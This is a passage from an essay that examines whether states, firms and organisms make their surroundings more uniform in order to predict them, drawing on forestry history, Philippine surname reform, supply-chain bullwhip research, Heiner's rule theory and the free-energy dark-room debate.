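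A state that governs by categories can also change the world unintentionally. From the 1790s, France taxed houses by their doors and windows. Inspectors could count these from outside, and the number was a fair guide to a house's size. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, which the treasury didn't want because it collected less tax from them. According to Scott, the lack of openings harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

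### Surnames in the Philippines

In November 1849, Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor general of the Philippines, ordered families without an inherited surname to take one from a catalogue. *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos* (Cruikshank, 2021) gives his reasons in translation. Clavería complained that thousands of unrelated people used the same saints' names, and that parents didn't pass their names on to their children. This caused confusion in the courts and in public finance, and made it hard to tell whether a couple were too closely related to marry. He also expected a register of the new names to help officials collect taxes, enforce compulsory labour, and find unauthorised migrants and hidden taxpayers.

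The catalogue had 60,662 names, including Spanish surnames, indigenous names, and words for plants, minerals and places. Provincial governors sent all or part of it to each parish priest. The priest sent local officials to visit every family, settled objections and prepared the final list in three clean copies. Families that had passed down a surname for several generations could keep it.

The decree changed people's names to suit a register, and it made families easier to trace by giving them a much wider range of surnames and a uniform rule for inheriting them. In a hypothetical town of 14,000 people with only eight surnames, all equally common, 1,750 people would share each one, and a person's surname would have an entropy of 3 bits. If the town then adopted 1,024 equally common surnames, only about 14 people would share each, and the entropy would rise to 10 bits. If parents had chosen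 their children's surnames at random from the original eight, an official who knew the father's surname would still have had 3 bits of uncertainty about the child's. Once children inherit the father's surname, that uncertainty falls to 0.

Many towns received only a few pages of the alphabetical list, so most of their surnames began with the same letter. The Philippine Star's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023) reports that many Filipinos still take a shared surname as a sign of kinship, or a Spanish one as a sign of Spanish ancestry, even though their ancestors may only have chosen names from the same page.

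Some of the priests who had to carry out the decree objected. Victorino del Moral, a Franciscan, had about 14,000 parishioners in a town centre and 61 outlying settlements. He wrote in 1850 that many local officials could barely write, that he couldn't pay for scribes, and that people moved between provinces too often for anyone to track. Even the existing list for church and tax purposes was incomplete. He blamed the confusion in court more on ignorance, poor memory and deliberate misrepresentation than on the saints' names. He also feared unrest, because the authorities had crushed a religious uprising in the area only nine years earlier.

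Cruikshank finds the practical objections less convincing than the political one. The archbishop of Manila had already suggested a simpler procedure, in which heads of families would come to the priest, who would write down their new names. But del Moral's letter shows that the decree moved much of the work of identifying people to the parishes, away from the officials who wanted the information.

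### What historians dispute about the foresters' motives

Scott treats easier counting as a major reason for planting uniform stands of trees. Historians disagree about what the rulers and their foresters were trying to achieve.

Eighteenth-century German rulers often justified strict forest management by saying that wood was running out. Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, examines these alarms about a "wood famine". He had argued that they were often a way for the authorities to restrict how people used the forest, so that the state could control the supply of wood and raise its price. According to Schenk (2006), in *Wood shortage in the 18th century?*, forest historians objected in the early 1990s that the complaints reflected real shortages, and the dispute led to many new studies. Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, thinks general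 or regional shortages were quite possible. He also describes careful registers and maps of woodland in the Harz Mountains, made to show how much wood there was.

Neither side needs to assume that foresters wanted uniformity for its own sake. A ruler who feared a shortage would want more timber, and one who wanted higher prices would want control of the supply. Spruce also grows fast, survives on poor soils and produces straight timber, all advantages unrelated to counting. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Saxon forester Max Pressler argued that foresters should maximise the financial return on land, which favoured fast-growing conifers that they could cut fairly young.

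A forester with a perfect, yearly updated inventory of an old mixed forest would not need to simplify it to count the wood, but would still replace it with spruce if spruce earned more money. Modern foresters are fairly close to this position. They can estimate the wood in mixed stands with sample plots and laser scans from aircraft, yet many still plant stands of a single species. Like the ants that kill other plants around their host trees, these foresters seem to want what such stands provide. Easier counting may have mattered more to eighteenth-century foresters, who had cruder methods.

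Foresters also never agreed that rational management meant uniform planting. Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, argued for mixed forests in an 1886 book. The Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman wanted forests to produce as much timber as possible, but in the 1920s he condemned pure conifer plantations on former beech land because he thought fallen beech leaves kept the soil fertile. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers?* challenges the idea that scientific forestry was purely German, partly by noting that French works on forestry were translated into German in the 1760s. Scott's story fits one influential school of foresters better than the profession as a whole.

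### Whether single-species stands grow worse

Scott reported that the first crop of planted spruce often did very well, because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up, but that later crops did worse. He quoted an estimate by the forester Richard Plochmann that production fell by 20–30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

The cause of such declines is hard to establish. Drought, air pollution and the old practice of raking up fallen leaves for animal bedding can all reduce growth, and foresters planted spruce in many places too warm and dry for it. Such declines can be avoided. In South Australia, second crops of pine grew less well than the first until foresters began to control weeds and leave cut branches on the ground to rot.

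In 2014, Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported on Central European forest plots with records going back to 1870. Spruce and beech stands were adding 10–30% more wood a year than comparable stands had in 1960, probably in part because of warmer weather and longer growing seasons. This is evidence against a general collapse in yields, but replanting spruce may still do harm, since faster growth could hide some damage to the soil.

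Comparisons of mixed and single-species stands give more direct evidence. Hervé Jactel and colleagues (2018) combined 126 such comparisons from 60 sites on five continents. On average, mixed stands produced 15% more wood than the mean of the same species grown separately. Their production was not clearly different from that of the most productive of those species grown alone.

A forester deciding what to plant cares how a mixture compares with the best single species, as well as with the average. Suppose pure spruce adds 10 cubic metres of wood per hectare a year and pure beech adds 6. A mixture that grows 15% more than their average of 8 adds 9.2, which is still slightly less than pure spruce.

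Feng and colleagues (2022) compared planted stands of one species with matched stands of several. The mixed stands had 25.5% more above-ground biomass, and their trees were 5.4% taller on average. The benefit varied with the age of the stand, the planting density, the temperature and how much the species' leaves differed.

Jactel, Moreira and Castagneyrol (2021) analysed more than 600 comparisons and found that mixed stands also suffer less insect damage on average. The benefit came mainly from reduced damage by specialists, insects that feed on only a few related species, when the trees in the mixture were distantly related. Specialists may have trouble finding their hosts among other trees, while insects that eat many species can move from one to the next.

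Mixing species can also make the supply of wood steadier. If the yearly growth of each of two species has a standard deviation of 20% of its average, and their good and bad years are independent, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of only about 14%. In 2017, Miren del Río and colleagues reported that over 15 years, growth in European pine and beech forests was steadier in mixed stands than in pure ones, although the individual species did not grow more steadily in the mixture. Planting a single species can make it easier to calculate how much wood a forest holds, but it can also make the future supply less dependable.

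Losses can also be sudden. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a report in *Science* by Gabriel Popkin about a couple who owned nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany. Within four years, a hillside of tall, neatly arranged spruce they had planned to sell became an open slope covered in brambles. Popkin attributes the wider dieback to climate change. Every tree in a pure stand is vulnerable to the same threats, though we can't tell from one hillside how a mixed stand would have fared.

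### Measuring how well states know their people

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang looked for a way to compare how legible different populations are. In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), they linked census accuracy to the presence of the state. In *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), they measured accuracy by errors in reported ages.

People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so too many of the ages in a census end in 0 or 5. Lee and Zhang measured this with the Myers index. After a correction for the fact that most populations have more younger people than older ones, each final digit should account for about 10% of ages. The index is half the sum of the differences from 10%. Suppose 25% of ages end in 0, 15% end in 5, and 7.5% end in each of the other eight digits. The index is

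(15 + 5 + 8 × 2.5) / 2 = 20

which means that at least 20% of people would have to give a different final digit to make the digits even.

Lee and Zhang reason that a state with a strong local presence registers births and issues documents, so people know their ages and officials can check them. According to Knowt's *Legibility and State Capacity*, a set of study notes on the research, the data came from 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. Lee and Zhang predicted that states whose censuses recorded ages more accurately would be better at collecting tax and providing public services, and the results supported this prediction.

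This link is hard to interpret because schooling makes people more likely to know their ages, and educated populations tend to be richer and easier to tax for other reasons. A state that already collects a lot of tax can also afford a better census. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) combine a comparison across countries with historical case studies of Argentina and Chile, and conclude that accurate information does help states to raise revenue.

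Whichever way causation runs, the index measures how well a state can describe its people, not whether the state has made them more alike. If everyone gave an age ending in 0, the record would be simpler, and the final digit would have an entropy of 0 bits, compared with about 3.3 bits for accurate ages. But a recruiting officer would find it hard to tell who was 18. As with the surnames, useful records often need more detail.

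### Why rulers want legibility and who benefits

Sotala proposed predictability as a means to other ends, so his claim could hold even if rulers don't enjoy order for its own sake. The surname decree fits his claim quite well, since one register of names would help officials with different aims, whether they dealt with taxes, compulsory labour, court cases or marriages.

But rulers don't always want more legibility. Using evidence from colonial Mexico, *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) argues that central rulers often leave areas they know little about to local elites, who keep some of the revenue and control. A census or tax office brings the ruler little immediate benefit while that arrangement lasts, but becomes worth paying for once the ruler replaces the elites with officials who need supervision.

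Suppose a province produces 1,000 coins a year in tax and a local lord keeps 300. After a survey costing 1,500 coins, a salaried official could replace the lord and collect the tax for 100 a year. The ruler would gain 200 coins a year and recover the cost of the survey in seven and a half years. A ruler who expects to lose the province in five years should therefore leave it unsurveyed, though one with a strong drive for predictability might order the survey anyway.

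*Great revenue divergence* similarly treats legibility as one option among several. In its model, a government can raise money with little effort, invest in detailed information, or favour its cronies. High revenue lasts only when the public wants an active state and the bureaucracy can support one. Western governments collected little in the nineteenth century, when demand for public services was lower.

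Local intermediaries can profit from poor records. Magiya (2021) argues that in the Ottoman Empire, people who held the right to collect taxes had more bargaining power when the state didn't know where people lived or what they grew. These collectors could also undercount the population. Better records would have helped the treasury and hurt the collectors. Farmers might have gained if the collectors had been overcharging them, or lost if the undercount had kept their taxes low.

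Records that make a place easier for officials to understand can make life there harder for local people to understand. Villagers generally knew who could graze animals on which field and when, but under a land register they might need a surveyor or a lawyer to defend the same right. The register reduced the number of rules an official in the capital had to deal with, but added to those the villagers already had from their own customs.

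Being easy to identify can also help people. A farmer with a registered title may find it easier to sell land or defend it against a powerful neighbour, and a health service needs to know where children live in order to vaccinate them. Scott accepted that states use the same kind of knowledge for good and harmful purposes. He cited a map that the Amsterdam statistics office made in 1941, during the German occupation, showing how many Jews lived in each part of the city. The map drew on good population records, and the occupiers used such information to deport people.

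## Firms that even out work and follow rules

States standardise land and names partly to make them easier to tax, while companies, schools and hospitals mostly try to steady the conditions around their own work. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson argued that an organisation's technical core, the part that does its main work, runs most efficiently when outside changes don't reach it. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the methods he expected organisations to use to protect it, and the table gives everyday examples of them.

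| Method | Example | What becomes steadier |
|---|---|---|
| Holding stock | a bakery keeps two weeks' flour | the supply of flour to the ovens |
| Smoothing | a railway charges more in the rush hour | the number of passengers on each train |
| Forecasting | a toy factory trains extra staff before Christmas | nothing outside, but the factory is ready |
| Rationing | a hospital postpones routine operations during a flu outbreak | the workload of the operating theatres |

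Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, note that holding stock reduces fluctuations inside the organisation, while smoothing reduces them outside it. Holding stock leaves the bakery's deliveries as irregular as before, but the railway's smoothing has changed when people travel. Smoothing is therefore the method most directly relevant to Sotala's proposal.

Thompson expected organisations to forecast the changes they couldn't absorb or smooth out. He expected them to ration only when the other methods failed, because the core works below full capacity when they ration. If managers only wanted to know what was coming, they would have no reason to reduce variation they could already forecast.

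Kamps and Pólos rewrote Thompson's argument in formal logic and derived versions of four of the five propositions in the chapter that sets out these methods. One of their premises is that organisations try to reduce uncertainty for any part they judge by its technical efficiency. All the explanations in the theory depend on that premise, so the proofs show how an organisation would behave if it wanted less uncertainty, but they can't be evidence for the premise itself.

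The logic also predicts that organisations try to loosen fixed restrictions, such as new laws, as well as even out fluctuations. Thompson hadn't predicted the loosening. Kamps and Pólos cite research in which American employers collectively influenced what counted as complying with equal-employment laws. They also suggest that small firms fail so often partly because the owner does the core work too, so nobody shields that work from the outside world. But small firms also usually have less money to fall back on, which could explain some of the failures.

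Few researchers have tested Thompson's ideas about buffering directly. Lynn (2005), in *Organizational Buffering*, counted five studies, and the three closest to the theory gave mixed results. One found that school systems shielded their core work more than oil producers did. Thompson had expected the opposite, because the people a school serves come inside and bring disturbances with them. Another found that organisations buffered more if they were larger or faced more uncertainty. The third found that firms that owned several stages of production did better than rivals that didn't, because their knowledge stayed accurate for longer. That result is closest to Sotala's idea, since the benefit came from knowledge rather than an uninterrupted supply.

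### Levelled production at Toyota

Toyota calls its version of smoothing *heijunka*. Toyota UK's *Heijunka* describes it as finding an average production volume and keeping to it, so that work is even across Toyota's departments and suppliers.

Suppose customers order 50, 150, 100, 80 and 120 cars on the five days of a week. A factory that built each day's orders would need enough workers and machines for 150 cars, and many of them would be idle on Monday. If it builds 100 a day instead, it ends Monday with 50 spare cars, uses them on Tuesday, has 20 spare again on Thursday and finishes the week with none. Production is constant, but the stock of finished cars goes up and down. If the 150 orders had come first, 50 customers would have had to wait.

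Levelling also affects the order in which a factory builds its models. If a line that makes 200 saloons and 100 estates a day builds all the saloons first, the team making estate seats has nothing to do for most of the day and too much to do at the end. If the line instead repeats a pattern of two saloons and an estate, the teams making saloon seats and estate seats can both work at a constant rate. This makes each hour's production more like the next, but neighbouring cars on the line differ more often, so the assembly workers have to switch between models all day.

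Toyota says its production system aims to eliminate waste and deliver good vehicles quickly and cheaply. Steady work is a means to those ends. The Lean Enterprise Institute published an account by someone who trained in Japan under an expert from one of Toyota's suppliers. The expert taught that levelling should first create stability, which makes the work easier to improve, and that a factory can later become more flexible and responsive. On this view, a factory steadies its work partly to prepare for serving customers whose demands vary.

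Levelling is harder to justify when demand is difficult to forecast. *Impact and Critical Factors in Heijunka Implementation* compares the costs of three plans for a factory with such demand: making every product to order, levelling production each week, and changing between products as rarely as possible. Making to order makes the factory's workload vary as much as customers' orders do. Long runs of one product save time on changeovers, but the factory has to store more goods or make customers wait.

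Critics of Thompson whom Lynn reviews argue that stock is expensive and can make employees complacent, and that workers shielded from customers are slow to notice what those customers want. Evening out production partly answers these critics, because it lets a factory hold fewer parts. The organisation theorist Louis Pondy went further, arguing that advice to shield an organisation from complexity rested on a mistaken idea of how open systems work. In his account, an open system keeps its parts different from each other and resists uniformity.

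### Why uneven work makes jobs wait

A standard approximation named after the mathematician John Kingman shows how much irregularity can cost. Hossfeld (2021) gives it in a form equivalent to

W ≈ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2) × τ

W is the average time a job waits before work on it starts, and τ is the average time the job takes. The utilisation, ρ, is the share of time the machine or worker is busy. The other two terms measure irregularity: cₐ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and cₛ is the same ratio for the time each job takes.

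Suppose a machine is busy 90% of the time and jobs take 10 minutes on average. If cₐ² and cₛ² are both 1, the average wait is

9 × 1 × 10 = 90 minutes

If both fall to 0.25, the wait drops to 22.5 minutes, although the machine does as much work as before. To get the same wait without reducing the irregularity, the firm would have to lower utilisation to about 69%. Evening out the work therefore saves the firm from buying a lot of spare capacity. At 50% utilisation, the wait would be only 10 minutes even with the irregular jobs, so a firm with plenty of idle machines has much less reason to even out its work.

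AllAboutLean, a manufacturing website, warns that the formula is approximate. It assumes high utilisation and independent arrival and service times, and covers only one process, while most factories have many.

The formula deals with random arrivals, but jobs can queue even when everyone knows exactly when they are coming. Suppose ten lorries reach a warehouse at eight o'clock every morning, and its only loading bay needs 10 minutes to unload each one. The last lorry waits 90 minutes, and the average wait is 45. If the lorries come 10 minutes apart, none of them waits.

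A forecast would help if the manager could use it to open a second bay at eight. With only one bay, drivers would just know how long they had to wait. Spreading out the arrivals would help the warehouse even if the manager had a complete forecast, so smoothing of this kind isn't evidence that managers want predictability.

### How stocks can make orders less steady

A firm that protects itself from fluctuations can make them worse for its suppliers. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this as the bullwhip effect, a name that Procter & Gamble had used. Managers at Hewlett-Packard found that a large reseller's orders for one of the company's printers fluctuated much more than the reseller's sales, and that the printer division's orders for circuits fluctuated even more.

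One cause is that firms treat a change in orders as a sign of future demand. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each expect next week's demand to match this week's, and each want to end the week with enough stock for the next two weeks. Assume for simplicity that deliveries arrive immediately.

| Week | Shop's sales | Shop's order | Wholesaler's order to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
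| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In the second week, the shop replaces the 110 items it sold and orders 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler receives this order for 130 items and also orders extra to raise its own stock, but by a larger amount. A single 10% rise in sales thus causes a 90% rise in orders to the factory, followed by a sharp fall.

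Lee and his co-authors identified three other causes: firms place orders in large batches, buy extra during price promotions, and exaggerate their orders when goods are scarce. This last habit can make Thompson's rationing counterproductive. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a shop that needs 50 items has a reason to order 100, and the supplier can no longer tell how many items its customers want.

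The effect isn't universal. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for it in American industry data. They counted an industry as amplifying demand if the goods flowing into it had a greater variance than its sales. Wholesale industries generally amplified demand, but retail and most manufacturing industries did not. Of 75 industries, 39 amplified demand before the researchers removed seasonal patterns from the data, and 61 did afterwards.

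*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* also reports that industries with highly seasonal demand tended to smooth out the swings, while those with little seasonality tended to amplify them. But seasonal changes are among the easiest for a firm to predict. If a factory sells 50 heaters a week for half the year and 150 a week for the other half, it can make a steady 100 a week only by building up 1,300 heaters before the busy season. It needs that stock even if its forecast is perfect, and it can plan for it because it knows when the busy season will start. These firms use predictability to keep production steady, whereas agents in Sotala's proposal simplify things in order to predict them.

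Later studies of individual companies also found that some amplified swings in demand and others didn't. In 2012, Robert Bray and Haim Mendelson found that about two-thirds of 4,689 American public companies did. Companies differed so much that case studies, which tend to feature firms with a serious problem, are a poor guide to the average. In 2014, Shan and colleagues found a similar proportion among more than 1,200 Chinese companies. Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt (2017), in *In search of intra-industry bullwhips*, looked within industries to see whether the extra variation arose in shipping, manufacturing or ordering, which matters to a firm trying to reduce it.

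A firm can also smooth its production and still have it vary more than its sales. In a 2015 study of 162 car models, Bray and Mendelson estimated that production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales, but would have been 22% more variable if the makers hadn't deliberately stabilised it. Production varied more than sales for almost every model, yet the makers smoothed production of three-quarters of the models by at least 5%. Comparing production with sales alone would not have revealed this smoothing.

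The carmakers made production more predictable as well as steadier. This is better evidence for Sotala's claim than a seasonal stock of heaters, because it concerns changes the carmakers couldn't foresee. But a late change of plan can mean paying for overtime or for parts nobody needs, so cost alone could explain why they avoided such changes.

In a laboratory game published in 2014, Rachel Croson and colleagues had players manage the stages of a supply chain, and everyone knew that customers would buy the same amount every week. Orders still swung up and down. The researchers thought this was partly because players didn't trust each other to order sensibly, and they found that the swings were smaller when players held some extra stock. So stock can steady a supply chain as well as disturb it. In the earlier example, the trouble came from how the shop and the wholesaler adjusted their stocks,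 and it would have been smaller if they had waited before treating one good week as a trend.

### Rules that leave out useful options

Firms also make their own behaviour more regular by following rules. In a 1983 paper, the economist Ronald Heiner argued that rules suit agents who can't reliably tell which situation they are in. An extra option can help in some situations, but such an agent will sometimes use it in the wrong ones.

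Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a teaching summary of the paper, gives his reliability condition in words: an agent should allow itself an action only if the expected gain from choosing it at the right time exceeds the expected loss from choosing it at the wrong time. In symbols, this is

r / w > (l / g) × ((1 − p) / p)

Here p is how often the circumstances are right for the action, g is the gain from taking it then, and l is the loss from taking it at any other time. The agent takes the action with probability r when it is right and with probability w when it is wrong.

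Suppose a shop's owner is deciding whether to let the manager place rush orders. In one week out of ten, demand really has jumped and a rush order gains €800. In any other week it loses €200. The right-hand side is

(200 / 800) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 2.25

The manager recognises 60% of the real jumps but also sees a jump in 30% of ordinary weeks, so r / w is 2, which is too low to justify rush orders. They would gain an average of €48 a week and lose €54, so the owner does better by banning them, even though the firm then misses every real jump. If training reduced the false alarms to 20% of ordinary weeks, r / w would be 3 and the average loss would fall to €36, so the owner should allow rush orders.

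The same reasoning applies more strongly to rare events. If demand jumped in only one week out of fifty, the manager would have to be more than 12 times as likely to order in the right week as in a wrong one. Heiner expected agents to ignore many actions that would help in unusual conditions, and to use fewer options as their uncertainty grew. An agent who understood everything would respond to every small change, and might be much harder to predict.

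In Thompson's account, which seems to differ from Heiner's, departments in stable surroundings rely on rules, while those facing large or unpredictable changes monitor the situation and plan their responses. The two views are compatible if monitoring works. A department that watches its market closely may raise r and lower w enough to justify more options. If the market is too confusing for that, Heiner's argument supports a simple rule. *Predictable Behavior in Financial Markets* (Kaen and Rosenman, 1986) offered some evidence for Heiner's hypothesis, but patterns in a market only indirectly test how one firm chooses its rules.

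Heiner's argument explains why behaviour becomes predictable, but not why surroundings would become more uniform. Banning rush orders simplifies the shop owner's work, but demand jumps just as often as before. Personal routines can likewise simplify what a person does without making the world less varied.

But one firm's behaviour is part of another firm's surroundings. The shop's wholesaler no longer gets rush orders from it, so the rule has made the wholesaler's week easier to predict. Langlois (2019) describes the economist Andrew Schotter's idea that social institutions are ways of reducing the entropy of the environment. If two agents each have three possible actions, there are nine combinations. The entropy is about 3.17 bits when all nine are equally likely, and 0 when the agents always settle on the same one.

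Suppose the three actions are delivery times at a warehouse. If one lorry always comes at eight and the other at ten, neither has to wait, but if both always come at eight, one of them waits every day. The entropy is 0 in both cases because the arrivals are perfectly predictable, so the firms must have a reason other than predictability to prefer the first arrangement.

### Process standards and new technology

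Some firms take rule-following further by adopting a formal standard for how they work, such as one from ISO 9000, an international family of quality-management standards. To get a certificate, a firm writes down its procedures, and outside auditors check that staff follow them. Many firms apply because their customers insist on it, so the popularity of these certificates doesn't show that managers like uniformity.

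In *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied how such practices affect innovation by following patents and ISO 9000 certificates in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. They judged how far a patent built on familiar knowledge by checking whether the earlier patents it cited were ones the firm owned or had cited before.

In both industries, firms with more process management produced more patents based on knowledge they already had, and these made up a larger share of their patents. Benner and Tushman suggest that these practices reduce variation in how people work and favour projects whose benefits are easy to measure. The benefits of an unfamiliar technology are usually hard to measure at first.

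A larger share of familiar patents doesn't necessarily mean that a firm explored less. If a firm goes from 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar patents a year to 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar, the familiar share rises from 50% to 67%, but the firm is exploring as much as before. The firms also chose when to seek certificates, and one that already planned to concentrate on its existing products would have had more reason to seek them.

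Benner's later paper, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, follows photography companies over a decade when digital technology was replacing film. Companies that did more process management responded less to new generations of digital technology, especially if they were already established in film. This is a harder test of process management than counting patents, because film companies needed new products to replace film.

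Results for other firms vary. In a 2016 review of research on ISO 9001, a standard in the ISO 9000 family, Basak Manders and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether it helps or hinders new products. In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel reported that nearly 1,000 Californian employers that adopted ISO 9001 had faster growth in sales and employment than similar employers that didn't, and were more likely to survive. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, such practices give a firm little lasting advantage once its competitors have adopted them too.

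Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management*, argue that process management suits organisations in stable conditions but fits badly with anything beyond small improvements. They recommend keeping it away from people exploring new technology. Managers would then protect experimental work from the firm's own routines, as well as protecting routine work from change outside the firm, as Thompson wanted.

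## What theories of regulation and prediction imply

Thompson expected organisations to shield their core work while conditions outside kept changing. In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described living things in much the same way. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He pointed out that an animal stays alive only while a few "essential variables", such as its temperature and blood sugar, remain within limits. His account doesn't require the animal's surroundings to be steady.

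Theories that the brain minimises prediction error seem to imply that every animal has a reason to seek surroundings without surprises. A more recent mathematical model describes when an animal that learns would benefit from slowing the changes around it.

### Ashby and the need for varied responses

Suppose a house faces eight equally likely kinds of weather, each of which would leave it at a different temperature if the heating never changed. An owner with one heating setting gets eight indoor temperatures. With four settings, the owner can cut these to two at best, and with eight settings to one. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In terms of entropy,

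H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

so with four settings the indoor temperature still has at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty. The law assumes that no single setting gives the same temperature in two kinds of weather.

The owner varies the heating to keep the temperature steady, as honeybees do in their nests, but doesn't change the weather. Under the formula, an owner who can't add settings could instead insulate the house so well that only four kinds of weather affect the temperature indoors. The disturbances that get through then carry 2 bits, so four settings are enough. Ashby gave the tortoise's shell as an example of this kind of defence.

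An agent with too few responses therefore has a reason to reduce the variety of what reaches it. This is the closest Ashby's account comes to Sotala's. But the tortoise only needs its shell to block blows and bites, not to make the world outside simpler.

Ashby's later work gave prediction a larger role. In 1970, he and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They called the method of waiting for an error before responding "primitive and demonstrably inferior" (quoted in Klein, 2020, *Predictive Processing*). A thermostat that starts the boiler only after a room has cooled will always let it cool a little, while an owner who expects a frost can turn the heating up beforehand. A regulator therefore benefits when disturbances are predictable, but the owner can get that benefit from a forecast without changing the weather.

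### The dark room objection

In predictive processing theories, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to reduce its errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended this idea to all living things and called it the free-energy principle. Under this principle, an organism has to keep its surprise low, measured in bits as in the infant experiments. Surprise depends on how probable a sensation is under the organism's model, which here means whatever makes some sensations more likely than others for it, including its body and what it has learned. Organisms usually can't calculate their surprise. According to *Born to act*, they instead reduce free energy, which they can calculate and which is never lower than the surprise.

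An organism can close the gap between its model and the world by changing either one. Lundh (2026) gives examples of both in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. A person changes their model when they look again at what they took for an apple and see that it is a frog, and they change the world when they open a window in a hot room.

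If every action serves to reduce surprise, then reducing surprise looks like a very general drive of the kind Sotala proposed. But this also seems to imply that an animal should find a dark, quiet place where nothing happens and stay there, which very few animals do.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If a theorist can credit animals with any expectations at all, the claim that they reduce surprise is true by definition. If animals have no expectations beyond how often each sensation has occurred, the theory implies that they should go to the dark room.

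Friston replies that surprise depends on an animal's model of its surroundings as well as on its sensations. Suppose an animal expects to see light 90% of the time and darkness 10% of the time. A moment of light has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a moment of darkness has 3.32 bits. In a permanently dark room, the entropy of what the animal sees is 0 bits, but its average surprise is 3.32 bits. Outdoors, where it sees light 90% of the time, its average surprise is 0.47 bits, so it should leave the room. An animal adapted to caves would have the opposite expectations and should stay.

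This answers the objection as stated, but the same animal's average surprise would be lower in a room where the light was always on (0.15 bits) than outdoors. The reply therefore explains why the animal avoids darkness but not why it avoids monotony.

The expectations also have to stay fixed despite experience. If the animal learned them from what it saw, it would come to expect darkness after a few weeks in the dark, and the room would no longer surprise it. Friston and colleagues suggest that evolution supplies some of the expectations. Friston accepts that the argument is circular, since it amounts to saying that animals that can live in dark rooms are the ones that exist there. He compares it to saying that surviving organisms are the fit ones. The philosopher Clark is sympathetic to the theory but worries that it may be too accommodating, because it is compatible with so many ways of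 life.

### The exchange of 2020

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020 in *The Dark Room Problem*. They point out that hunger doesn't explain why someone would leave the room, because a person lying there can easily predict getting hungry. They quote an earlier paper by Klein, who wrote that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die, which isn't hard to predict.

They also leave it unclear why people act instead of changing their predictions. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by predicting that they won't, and changing the prediction may well take less effort than finding water. People do go without water when they are fasting or on hunger strike, or when they learn that the water is unsafe, which counts against the reply that they can't revise the prediction that they drink when thirsty.

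Sun and Firestone are mainly concerned about explanations that rely on people's predictions about themselves. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't keep still. No behaviour could count against such a theory. Sun and Firestone compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement is useless as an explanation if it can be applied to any behaviour.

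Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions have to be optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. The brain either acts to fulfil a prediction or revises the prediction, depending on its precision, which is roughly how much confidence the brain gives it. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones.

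A weighted average shows how this might work. Suppose the body predicts a blood sugar level of 5 and its sensors report 3. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the report, the combined estimate is

(9 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 4.8

The expectation has hardly moved, so most of the error remains until the person eats. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 3.2 and the person has mostly accepted the low level. The theory can therefore account for both eating and fasting, but it needs a way to find the weights that doesn't rely on watching what the person does.

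Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that evolution sets some expectations and that people acquire others through habit or from parents and peers. They argue that once researchers have specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, appeal to learning instead. An agent that wants to reduce error over a long period has to consider the free energy it can expect from whole sequences of actions. Part of the mathematical expression for this expected free energy rewards gaining information, so the agent should leave the room to explore, even if that brings more surprise at first. Seth and colleagues regard the free-energy principle as an untestable framework for producing testable hypotheses, and accept that the approach may not explain poetry or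 rollercoasters in detail.

Klein also responded, in a short letter never published in a journal, but he sided with Sun and Firestone. He argued that correcting errors can be slow. Someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant needs to revise their expectations quickly. Suppose there are 1,024 things they might have seen. A full description takes 10 bits. If the brain's higher levels learn only whether each guess is right or wrong, they need about 500 guesses on average. A more detailed error signal would be faster, but the most detailed one would carry as much information as the full description. Klein accepted that prediction errors work well in some parts of the brain, such as those that control movement. But he argued that a theory can fit behaviour without describing how a brain produces it.

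In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. An agent whose only expectations concerned its body should be happy to stay there, but people probably wouldn't be. The students who gave up their pay to leave a small, unchanging room provide some evidence for this.

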